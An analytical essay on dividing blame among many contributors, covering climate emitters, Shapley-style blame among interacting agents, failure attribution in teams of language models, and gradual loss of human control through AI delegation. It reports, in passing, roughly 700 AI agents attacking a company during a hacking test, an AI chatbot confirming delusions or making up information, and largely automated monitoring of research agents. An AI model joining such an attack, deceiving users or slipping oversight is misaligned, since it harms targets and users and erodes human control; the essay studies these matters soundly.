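Worldwide losses can be nearly additive even when individual losses are not. Suppose ten emitters each raise the sea by 1 centimetre, and a town floods if the rise exceeds 6 centimetres. The town would still flood without any one emitter, so each emitter's but-for contribution is zero. Now suppose there are 1,000 towns, with sea walls that fail at heights spread evenly across the 10 centimetres. Each centimetre floods another 100 towns, so each emitter's but-for contribution is 100 towns, and the ten contributions sum to all 1,000.

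Adding up losses over many regions and years smooths out thresholds in the same way. This smoothing and the near-proportional relationship between carbon dioxide and warming keep emitters' shares of global damage stable when the method or the other emitters change. The finding applies to modest changes in this system and doesn't carry over to harms that depend on a single threshold or on strong interactions among the contributors.

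## Attributing outcomes among interacting AI agents

When climate researchers remove one emitter from a model, they leave everyone else's emissions unchanged. That is harder to justify for agents (people or programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal), because agents respond to one another. If one driver had braked, the other might have swerved. Anyone who calculates v(S) for interacting agents therefore has to specify what the agents outside S would have done.

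### Blame for what a group could have prevented

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too, and the fish die out. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner bases blame on how much an agent believed it could have lowered the chance of the outcome. Under that definition, each fisherman's blame is close to zero because he rightly believed that he couldn't save the fish alone.

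Friedenberg and Halpern therefore define blame for groups first. A group's degree of blame is the most it could have lowered the probability of the outcome by coordinating, reduced according to how difficult coordinating would have been. The fishermen's blame as a group is high if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, but close to zero if no two of them speak the same language. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blame among its members, and justify this choice with Young's axioms.

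Here v(S) is the harm that S could have prevented, not the harm that S would have caused. By itself this doesn't change the shares. Ten of the 100 fishermen are enough to kill the fish, and 91 would have to hold back to save them, but each fisherman's Shapley value is 1/100 under either definition. An act adds the same amount to the harm caused in one order as it adds to the harm prevented in the reverse order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders.

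The cost of coordination affects how much blame a group bears, as another example shows. A committee of seven needs four yes votes to pass a bill that everyone wants passed, but five members vote no. The first member believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could use social pressure to raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n, and that switching her own vote would cost another 2,000. Pressure from all seven would have cut the chance of failure by about 0.45. Accounting for the cost lowers the group's blame to 0.390, of which her share is 0.073.

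A second member has the same beliefs as the first, but switching would have cost her only 500, so her share is 0.120. A third thinks social pressure is less effective. That lowers the group's blame to 0.317 but puts her share at 0.079, slightly above the first member's, because her own vote matters more when pressure has little effect. Even a member who voted yes bears a share of 0.022, since she could have pressured the others.

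These shares can't be added together because each rests on a different member's beliefs and costs. The rule is complete only if all seven shares are calculated from a single set of beliefs, and Friedenberg and Halpern don't say whose. They also cite a 1968 argument by Cooper that some collective responsibility can't be divided, just as no ingredient accounts for a definite part of a stew's flavour.

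### Two cars on a snowy road

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) analyse two self-driving cars that approach a junction in snow. Neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have left the first car with a 0.2 chance of failing to stop on the slippery road, and the second with a 0.6 chance.

Mu and Najib define v(S) as the lowest possible probability of a crash if the cars in S do what they actually did and every other car does its best to prevent it:

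- v(∅) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because both cars brake and crash only if both fail to stop.
- v({first}) = 0.6, because only the second car brakes.
- v({second}) = 0.2, because only the first car brakes.
- v({first, second}) = 1.

The first car's Shapley share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The second car's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. These sum to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is due to the snow, because the chance of a crash would have been 0.12 even if both cars had braked. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, both shares would be zero.

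The first car gets more because its braking would have done more good. Braking by the first car alone cuts the chance of a crash from 1 to 0.2, while braking by the second alone cuts it only to 0.6. This is a reasonable measure of what each could have prevented, but it rewards poor equipment. If the first car had gripped the road as badly as the second, its share would have been 0.32, half as much for the same conduct and the same crash. An owner could reduce a car's share by neglecting its tyres, unless the neglect also counts as an act.

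Mu and Najib assume that everyone outside S tries to prevent the crash, so each car's share also depends on what the other car could have done. If the second car could have stopped with certainty, its share would rise to 0.60 and the first car's would fall to 0.40. The same assumption can put most of the responsibility on someone who only failed to step in. Suppose a traffic controller could have stopped both cars remotely but did nothing. The controller's share would be about 0.51, compared with 0.35 for the first car and 0.15 for the second. That share may be right for someone whose job was to watch the junction, but few people would accept it for a passer-by who happened to have access to the switch.

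The assumption also ignores the difficulty of coordinating. Two cars can both brake without consulting each other, but a hundred fishermen may have no practical way to agree. Friedenberg and Halpern's discount for cost would then reduce the total blame.

In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapt this approach to a single recorded crash and apply it to three real crashes rebuilt in a driving simulator. For each moment, they let some drivers switch to the safest available action while the rest do what they actually did. They then assume that everyone drives as safely as possible from the next moment on. As a result, the method assigns little responsibility for an early mistake that careful driving could still have corrected, however reckless the mistake was.

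### Rules that charge more for better performance

If agents know how a rule will divide responsibility, they may change their behaviour to lower their shares. Mu and Najib model this by subtracting a penalty for responsibility from each agent's reward. Their worked example doesn't show whether the penalty helps, because its formulas give both cars zero responsibility when neither ever brakes, which contradicts the shares of 0.64 and 0.24.

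*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* divides the gap between a team's actual score and the best score it could have achieved. It attributes to each group of agents the improvement that group could have made while the others behaved as before. For the two cars, this gives the same Shapley shares as Mu and Najib's method. The paper also examines whether a rule for dividing blame satisfies performance monotonicity, which means that an agent's blame never rises when it switches to behaviour that gives the team an equal or better score.

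No rule can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for agents that could have added nothing by acting differently. Suppose a team of two scores 1 if both press a button and 0 otherwise. If neither presses, symmetry and efficiency give each half of the blame. If only Ann presses, she could have added nothing by acting differently, so she gets no blame and her partner gets all of it. Her partner doesn't press in either case, so the score is 0 whether Ann presses or not. Performance monotonicity therefore requires her blame to be the same in both cases, which contradicts the half and the zero that the other properties require.

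If pressing also lowers the team's score by 0.1, then once Ann's partner has failed to press, Ann improves the score by not pressing either. Yet the Shapley value raises her blame from 0.05 to 0.40. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. The added blame discourages agents from adapting sensibly to a bad partner, but it encourages each agent to do its part without waiting for the others.

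The same thing happens in a simulation in which two agents steer one figure across a grid where some squares carry penalties. The first agent chooses the moves, and the second can override them but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent plans using an estimate of how often the first will move well. Its blame under the but-for rule was lowest when this estimate was correct. Its blame under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index was lowest when the estimate was wrong, so an agent that wanted to minimise its blame would have a reason to act on a false belief about its partner.

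A second simulation tests coordination. Four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower path, and the team scores a point if at least m of them take the lower one and loses a point otherwise. All four always take the upper path. Besides the three familiar rules, the study includes two others. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without charging any group more than the improvement it could have made. Average participation, which is new, splits each group's possible improvement equally among its relevant members and then averages over all groups. Applied to this game, the formulas assign the following percentages of the total blame:

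| Agents needed (m) | But-for | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 73% | 150% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 150% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 50% | 100% |

Average participation never assigns more than the total blame, and it satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. However, it leaves nearly all of the blame unassigned when all four agents have to change together, and a but-for test is also least informative in that case.

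### When nobody knows exactly how the agents behave

These calculations require each agent's policy, which is the probability that it takes each action in each situation. In practice, an investigator has to estimate the policies from past behaviour. In the simulations, putting the best estimates into the Shapley formula typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty in the estimates.

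The study's remedy for uncertainty is to give each agent the lowest blame implied by any policy consistent with the evidence. It is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The remedy never assigns anyone too much blame, but the total shrinks as uncertainty grows, so the Shapley value no longer assigns all the blame. The cautious versions of the but-for rule and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the estimates were only slightly uncertain. Average participation stayed closest to its full-information result, although it assigned less blame in total than the Shapley value did. The study concludes that no method is best for every purpose.

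### More work, more blame

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that the Shapley value tends to put more blame on agents that contribute more to a shared task. Suppose an AI system grades 900 essays and gets 1% of them wrong, while a teacher grades 100 and gets 2% wrong. The system makes 9 of the 11 mistakes, so it is assigned 82% of the harm under any rule that divides up all the harm and, when effects are additive, assigns each agent the harm it adds. Yet the system is the more accurate grader.

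The figure is correct as a share of the mistakes, but it assumes that nobody would otherwise have graded those 900 essays. If the teacher had graded them at the teacher's own error rate, there would have been 18 mistakes instead of 9, and the system's but-for contribution would be −9. The objection is to the baseline, so changing the formula wouldn't answer it.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin change the baseline, comparing a system that refers uncertain cases to a person with one in which a person decides everything. If the person would have avoided an error, responsibility falls on the AI and whoever designed the rule for referring cases. If the person would have made the same error, responsibility falls on the person if the AI referred the case, and on the AI and the designer if it didn't. In that last situation a referral would have changed nothing, so holding the AI and the designer responsible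 enforces a standard of conduct rather than measuring an effect.

### Finding the faulty step in teams of language models

Developers now build teams of language models in which one agent plans, another searches the web and another writes code. When a team fails, developers want to know which agent to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure records from 127 such teams. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each record, which took 84 hours in all. The experts were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels, and settled those by discussion.

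Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to find the same agent and step. It read the record all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

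The best method for finding the step that caused a failure was barely better than chance, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest records, which had about 100 steps. The methods did better in aggregate. For the one team with many recorded failures, all three correctly identified the agent that caused failures most often. That is enough to help a developer decide what to repair first, but not to assign responsibility for a particular failure.

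*ReCast* (2026) repeats the step-by-step test with newer models, on these records and on a later collection called TraceElephant. Depending on the set of failures, GPT-5.6 Luna's first guess was right 16% to 32% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's was right 11% to 30% of the time. These results give little reason to trust a language model's reading of a record as evidence of what caused a failure, though stronger models might do better.

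Part of the difficulty comes from how the question is defined. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it, and acting correctly from then on, would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several such errors, they choose the earliest. Read literally, this definition always selects the first mistake, even one that later agents could easily have corrected, whereas the experts looked for the most serious one. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, also scores answers against one agent and one step, so its labels can't represent a failure that took two errors.

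*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows that several steps may have contributed to a failure, but doesn't divide the failure among them. A failure may also have contributors other than the agents, such as the system's designer, and dividing it only among the agents leaves them out. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 records in which poor coordination and faulty system design did as much harm as the mistakes of individual models.

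### An attack by about 700 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

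An agent's but-for contribution depends on whether the attack would have succeeded without that agent. With hundreds of others taking part, the attack probably would have succeeded in most cases, so most contributions would be zero. An agent whose messages had persuaded many others to join would be an exception, but only if the calculation accounts for how the others would have acted in its absence.

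Dividing the harm in proportion to contribution requires a measure of contribution that applies to every agent. Equal shares would assign 0.14% to each of the 700 participants, or 0.08% each if divided among all 1,200 agents. Shares based on message counts would treat an agent that argued against the attack the same as one that urged it on.

An investigator would have to simulate up to 1.2 million attacks to estimate Shapley values from a sample of 1,000 orders. Treating the agents as interchangeable would avoid these simulations, but only by assuming equal shares. Under Mu and Najib's assumption about outsiders, the about 500 agents that stayed out might also receive shares if they could have raised the alarm.

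Someone would also have to decide whether OpenAI's decision to run the test counts as a contributor. Suppose the attack required that decision and at least 70 of the 700 agents. The company's Shapley share would be about 90%, but it would fall to about 10% if the attack required at least 630 agents. If the 700 agents counted as a single contributor, the company's share would be 50% in both cases. The number of participants therefore doesn't determine anyone's share by itself. An investigator would also need to know how many agents the attack required and have a reason for counting them separately or as one contributor.

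### Rerunning events without one agent

Developers can obtain some of this information by saving the state of a team of agents, restoring it, removing or replacing one agent, and running the events again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that attribution requires running the alternative in this way. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that reruns a chosen step many times, measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, and estimates Shapley values when steps interact. The tool has so far been validated only on artificial cases with known answers.

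One rerun isn't enough to show whether a step caused a failure, because language models' outputs are partly random. Rerunning an early step also means rerunning everything after it, so a failure may disappear through luck at a later step. Small effects take many more runs to detect. If an attack succeeds about half the time and one agent changes that chance by 1/700, detecting the change takes roughly a million runs with the agent and another million without it.

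Replay also covers only the saved system. Developers can restore the agents' memories and messages, but they have to simulate the company under attack, its staff and anyone else who responded. In a society, almost everything that matters is outside any saved state. Nobody can return an economy or a government to last year and rerun it without one decision, so estimates of that decision's effects have to come from models or from comparisons with places that decided differently.

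## What share of lost human control belongs to one delegation

Estimating how a single delegation affects human control requires a theory of how delegations combine. Kulveit and colleagues give the most developed one. They argue that people could lose control through steps that each seem reasonable to whoever takes them, without any AI system seizing power.

### How delegations that look harmless could combine

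Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons: people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people. About 60% of US output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output, so companies in general have to attract both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all withhold their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because institutions have always needed them.

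Each delegation makes an institution need people slightly less. A company that lets an AI system choose its suppliers has hardly changed anything. But if most companies delegate most of their work, households no longer get most of their money from wages, and what people want has less influence on what the economy produces. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages also has less reason to care what workers think. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

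Losses of human control in one institution can worsen losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying for rules that let them replace more. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem to another institution. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, the payments make up for lost wages, but people then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

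Because of this reinforcement, we should expect the combined effect of several delegations to differ from the sum of their separate effects. Letting an AI system draft tax law might reduce citizens' influence only slightly while the state still depends on their taxes, but much more once it doesn't.

### Objections to the account

Kulveit and colleagues argue that prosperity could hide the loss of control, so people might not notice and stop it. In the milder of their two scenarios, people grow richer and public services improve while the share of decisions people make keeps shrinking, so the usual economic statistics look healthy. People struggle to meet basic needs only in the harsher scenario.

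Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments, markets and culture can spread harmful influence to one another as well as keep one another in check. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public opinion. But many countries did eventually restrict smoking, which suggests that the checks can work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the mechanisms in this account and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That is a substantial assumption, because the same economy would have to keep supplying chips and electricity throughout the upheaval.

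Relying on AI is also different from losing control to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts accumulated delegation as one possible route to disempowerment, but counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their practical influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. A hospital that can't run its rota without an AI system depends on that system, but its managers are still in control if they could switch to another one or rehire schedulers next year.

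Some delegations probably increase human control. An AI system that helps a town council understand a 900-page contract may make the council better able to negotiate it, and Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates that speak for people's interests as a possible remedy. Any harm function for delegations therefore has to allow some acts to contribute negative harm.

### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

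*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI use affects people's control over their own lives. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, and it covers individuals rather than institutions. Two of its authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could persuade them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into valuing it less, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

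A transcript seldom shows a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, for example, means the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information.

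That was the most common severe risk, at 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Severe risks to value judgements and actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind. For software development, which made up around 40% of use, the figure was less than 1%.

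Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of actual harm, and found it for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted, then returned to say they regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because they omit harmed users who never returned to complain.

The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human rater's, but on a four-level scale this counts a "moderate" as agreeing with a "severe". That matters because the main results are rates of severe cases. The screening step also lost slightly more than 10% of the conversations it should have kept, and one Claude model rated conversations in which other Claude models had taken part.

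Moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models had changed, and the kinds of people who sent feedback may have changed too.

### How much of its own research Anthropic has delegated

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of delegation inside one organisation. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while AI does most of the work.

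Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. No standard method exists for such measurements, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's own work.

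ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that an outside review by METR found Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions to the report make METR's work harder to check. So even the benefit of these delegations is uncertain, and the review includes no estimate of any loss of control.

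### Why neither measure supplies a harm function

Both measures count things people have handed over, or exchanges in which they might have handed over too much. The rules for dividing harm all require v(S), the loss of control that would result if a given set of delegations occurred and no others did.

The index is compatible with different amounts of lost control. If Claude's share of the work had been exactly 1% in February, it would have grown 26-fold by August. A loss of control proportional to that share would also have grown 26-fold, while a loss proportional to its square would have grown 676-fold. If people could still take back all the work whenever they liked, there might have been no loss.

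The conversation study has the same limitation, because Sharma and colleagues rated one transcript at a time. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting beliefs. They also argue that repeated episodes compound, but they didn't measure the combined effect of those 76,000. Their definition of disempowerment covers what happens to a person but not what the person can still do, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS doesn't count as disempowered. But human control over institutions depends largely on abilities people keep in reserve, such as running a benefits office by hand when its software goes wrong.

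Researchers have not even settled what quantity to measure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds the current discussion of the term "loss of control" to be "diverse and divided". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it, even for military systems alone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but leave open where the critical thresholds lie and how to tell helpful uses of AI from those that displace people.

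The literature gives a rough idea of how the harm accumulates. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that single agents rarely misbehave but that the consequences of one decision could grow as automation increases. On that account, harm would rise faster as automation increases. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes something closer to a threshold, in which many small disruptions weaken a society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

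### An invented model with 100 kinds of decision

A model with both shapes and invented numbers shows how the rules would work if someone had a harm function. Suppose a society makes 100 equally important kinds of decision, and that when it has delegated d of them, it has lost d²/100 points of control. If it has delegated 60, it has lost 36 points.

Removing any one of the 60 delegations would reduce the loss from 36 to 59²/100, or 34.81, so each has a but-for contribution of 1.19. These contributions sum to 71.4, nearly twice the loss. An equal share is 0.6, which is also the Shapley value because the delegations are identical.

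Each delegation's stand-alone contribution is 0.01. Someone would get this figure by checking one AI system in a society where people still made every other decision. All 60 delegations could pass such a check, because their stand-alone contributions sum to only 0.6, a sixtieth of the actual loss. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about how losses reinforce one another, approving systems one at a time on this basis would give no protection.

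With a threshold added, society loses a further 40 points once it has delegated more than 70 kinds of decision, perhaps because too few experienced people remain to run things when the systems fail.

| Decisions delegated | Total loss | Each but-for contribution | Sum of but-for contributions | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 36 | 1.19 | 71.4 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 49 | 1.39 | 97.3 | 0.70 |
| 71 | 90.41 | 41.41 | 2,940 | 1.27 |
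| 75 | 96.25 | 1.49 | 111.8 | 1.28 |

With 71 delegations, each one is decisive and has a but-for contribution of 41.41. With 75, none is decisive, and each contribution drops to 1.49, which includes none of the 40-point threshold loss. The contributions at 75 still add up to only 16% more than the true total, because double counting along the curve offsets the missing threshold loss. Someone who used the sum as a check might therefore think the method was working.

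The error matters to anyone who wants to undo the damage. If each of the 75 delegations accounts for 1.49 points, taking back five should recover about 7.5. In the model, it recovers 47.25, because it brings the number of delegations back to 70. A government that considered the delegations one at a time would find that reversing any one of them recovers little, and might leave all 75 in place.

The model also assumes that returning a decision to people restores their control over it, but they may no longer have the skill or staff to make it well. A society can therefore regain much less control by reversing a delegation today than it would have kept by never delegating, so anyone who reports a but-for figure has to say which of the two it measures.

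Nobody deciding on a new delegation knows exactly where the threshold is or how many decisions others have delegated. Suppose an organisation thinks that others have delegated between 61 and 80 kinds of decision, with each number equally likely. There is a 1 in 20 chance that the number is exactly 70, in which case one more would bring the extra loss of 40. This chance adds 2 points to the expected loss from delegating, and the curve adds about 1.4. The organisation should compare the total of about 3.4, which is more than two and a half times the equal share at 75, with the benefits of delegating.

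### When one delegation removes the check on another

Real delegations differ. In another invented example, a company can delegate its operations, its internal audit or both. Delegating only operations reduces control by 2 points, because human auditors can still catch problems. Delegating only the audit reduces it by 1, because the people who run the company still know what is happening. Delegating both reduces it by 10, because nobody is left to notice a problem.

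| Rule | Operations | Audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| But-for | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Shapley | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Operations first, then audit | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Seven of the ten points exist only because the company delegated both operations and the audit, and the Shapley value splits those seven equally. This is a reasonable way to divide the loss afterwards, but it would mislead a manager who has already delegated operations and is now considering the audit. If automating the audit has benefits worth 6 points, its Shapley value of 4.5 suggests going ahead, but doing so would add 8 points to the loss.

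Anthropic's research agents work under a partly similar arrangement, in which automated monitors check their actions. According to Mint, the monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those. Whether this loses any human control depends on how often the monitors miss something a person would have caught, which the published counts don't include.

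### If another system would have done the task

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states that keep people in charge to lose ground to those that don't. If they are right, refusing to delegate may only change who delegates. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar argument from Anthropic, that if one laboratory paused AI development alone, another would take the lead.

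In the 100-decision model, suppose that whenever one company refuses to delegate a decision, a competitor delegates it and wins the business. The number of delegations stays at 60, so each company's but-for contribution is 0. All 60 could use this argument, and nobody would be responsible for a loss of 36 points.

Switching to the Shapley value doesn't help. If replacements are always available, the loss is 36 for every set of companies, including the empty set, so the whole loss is in the baseline and a complete rule has nothing left to divide. The same problem arose with oil companies whose rivals might have sold the same oil. Solving it requires choosing a baseline rather than finding a better formula.

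The right baseline depends on the purpose. Someone dividing responsibility for a past loss can assume that each refused task would have stayed with people, since otherwise every participant could excuse itself by saying that others would have delegated the task anyway. Someone deciding whether to delegate needs a realistic estimate of the chance that a competitor would step in. If that chance is 80%, refusing prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 1.19, or about 0.24 points. Companies have an interest in overestimating that chance. They may also ignore differences between themselves and the competitor, which might act a year later or keep more people involved.

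A third purpose is deciding whether to negotiate a common limit. The relevant difference is then how much all the participants could prevent together, which is the full 36 points even if none could prevent any of it alone. Anthropic's proposal, as The Next Web describes it, follows this reasoning by calling for a way for laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together and verify that the others have done so.

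### Delegations that lead to more delegations

A delegation can also make later ones more likely. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, which leaves fewer people able to do the work and makes automating it more attractive. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar spiral in government. Officials come to see human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more, human skills decline, and eventually people can no longer contest what the systems do.

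In a small example reported by The Next Web, human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code. Delegating the writing had created a reason to delegate the review too.

A single user's trust can grow in the same way. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI system that can only give advice. The system gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how quickly that happens. A test at launch may correctly show that no single answer could do much harm, but that result goes out of date as people use the system.

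The but-for contribution of a decision not yet made should include these knock-on effects. If delegating operations would create a 50% chance that the company later delegates its audit too, the expected loss is 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 points, not 2.

Dividing a past loss is harder. Suppose that the 60 delegations in the larger model came in six groups of ten, and that in each group a pioneering delegation led to nine others that would not have happened without it. Removing a pioneer also removes its nine followers, which lowers the loss from 36 to 25:

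| Rule | Each pioneer | Each follower | Sum over all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | 11 | 1.19 | 130 |
| Equal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36 |
| Shapley | 3.06 | 0.33 | 36 |

The but-for sum is now more than three and a half times the loss, because it counts each follower's effect again under its pioneer. Dividing the loss equally ignores that some delegations brought about others. The Shapley value accounts for this by giving each pioneer slightly more than nine times a follower's share. But calculating it requires knowing which delegations would not have happened without which others. It also treats the followers as though they could not have acted independently, although somebody chose each of those delegations and could have refused.

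### How many delegations there were

Sharma and colleagues describe users who had Claude write their romantic messages, in conversations of 50 to 100 or more exchanges. This could count as one delegation of a courtship or as a hundred delegations of single messages. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. Managers had made a much smaller number of decisions about what those agents could do.

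The shares depend on how many separate acts the delegation is counted as. In the audit example, suppose that operations consists of purchasing and payments, and that delegating one without the other has no effect on control. If these count as separate acts, the Shapley value gives purchasing, payments and the audit 3.33 points each. The combined share of operations rises from 5.5 to 6.67 and the audit's share falls from 4.5 to 3.33, although the company has done nothing differently. The audit's but-for contribution is still 8, while purchasing and payments each have a but-for contribution of 9.

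Equal division is even more sensitive to how acts are counted. If one of the 60 delegations in the larger model appears in the records as four acts, there are 63 acts, and the organisation behind those four gets 2.29 points instead of 0.6. The organisation would have a strong reason to describe everything it does as one delegation. The judges in *Paroline* had similar difficulty deciding how many offenders to count.

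One could count everything a person or body decided at one time as a single act. Anthropic's billion agent decisions would then be consequences of a few human decisions, which suits the question of who gave up control. This way of counting isn't fully objective either, because a board that approved AI for the whole company in one vote could have voted on each department separately.

### Users, deployers and developers

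A delegation usually involves a developer who trains the model, a deployer who builds it into a product or a workplace, and a user who hands over the task. If all three were necessary for each of the 60 delegations, and no party took part in more than one, each of the 180 contributors would have a but-for contribution of 1.19. Those contributions would sum to about 214, for a loss of 36. The Shapley value would give each contributor 0.2.

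The parties are usually less separate than this, since many users rely on the same developer. Suppose one developer supplied all 60 systems, nobody could have replaced it, and each system had one user and no separate deployer. The developer's but-for contribution is then all 36 points. Its Shapley share is 12.1 points, and each user's is about 0.40. If a rival could have supplied equally good systems, the developer's but-for contribution would fall to zero. These figures depend at least as much on the market for AI models as on what the developer did.

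The conversation study shows how closely users' and developers' conduct can be connected. Users often asked Claude directly what to say or do, and rarely questioned the answer. In the feedback data, they also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment. Developers train models partly on people's preferences, so they can train in the behaviour that users reward. Sharma and colleagues found that even a system trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier ones. Someone who thinks developers should have known better could give them more weight than users, as the judges did with the hospital trust in *Webb*.

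### Using the rules before and after a loss

The rules need different information and suit different purposes:

| Rule | Data it needs | Where it goes wrong | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | A forecast with and without the delegation, including replacements and later delegations | Counts shared losses more than once, and can omit a threshold loss entirely | Deciding on the next delegation |
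| Stand-alone | The effect of the delegation if people made every other decision | Leaves out all interactions | Deciding on a first delegation that is unlikely to lead to others |
| Equal or proportional | The total loss and an agreed way of counting or weighing delegations | Treats delegating an audit like delegating the catering, unless the weights reflect the difference | Looking back at many similar delegations |
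| Shapley | The loss for every combination of delegations | Splits interactions equally and changes with the count | Looking back at a few delegations that clearly differ |

After control has been lost, a company can't hand back 0.6 points of it as it could repay money. But restoring control can cost money, for example to rehire auditors or to train officials to do a job that software had taken over. A government that wanted AI users to cover this cost could divide it in proportion to how much work each had delegated, much as New York tried to divide the cost of protecting its infrastructure. The government would need a measure like Anthropic's index for every company, with outsiders checking the ratings.

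The Shapley value can't be computed in practice for a whole society. With 100 kinds of decision that all differ, there are about 10³⁰ sets of them to evaluate, and no trustworthy simulator exists to evaluate even one.

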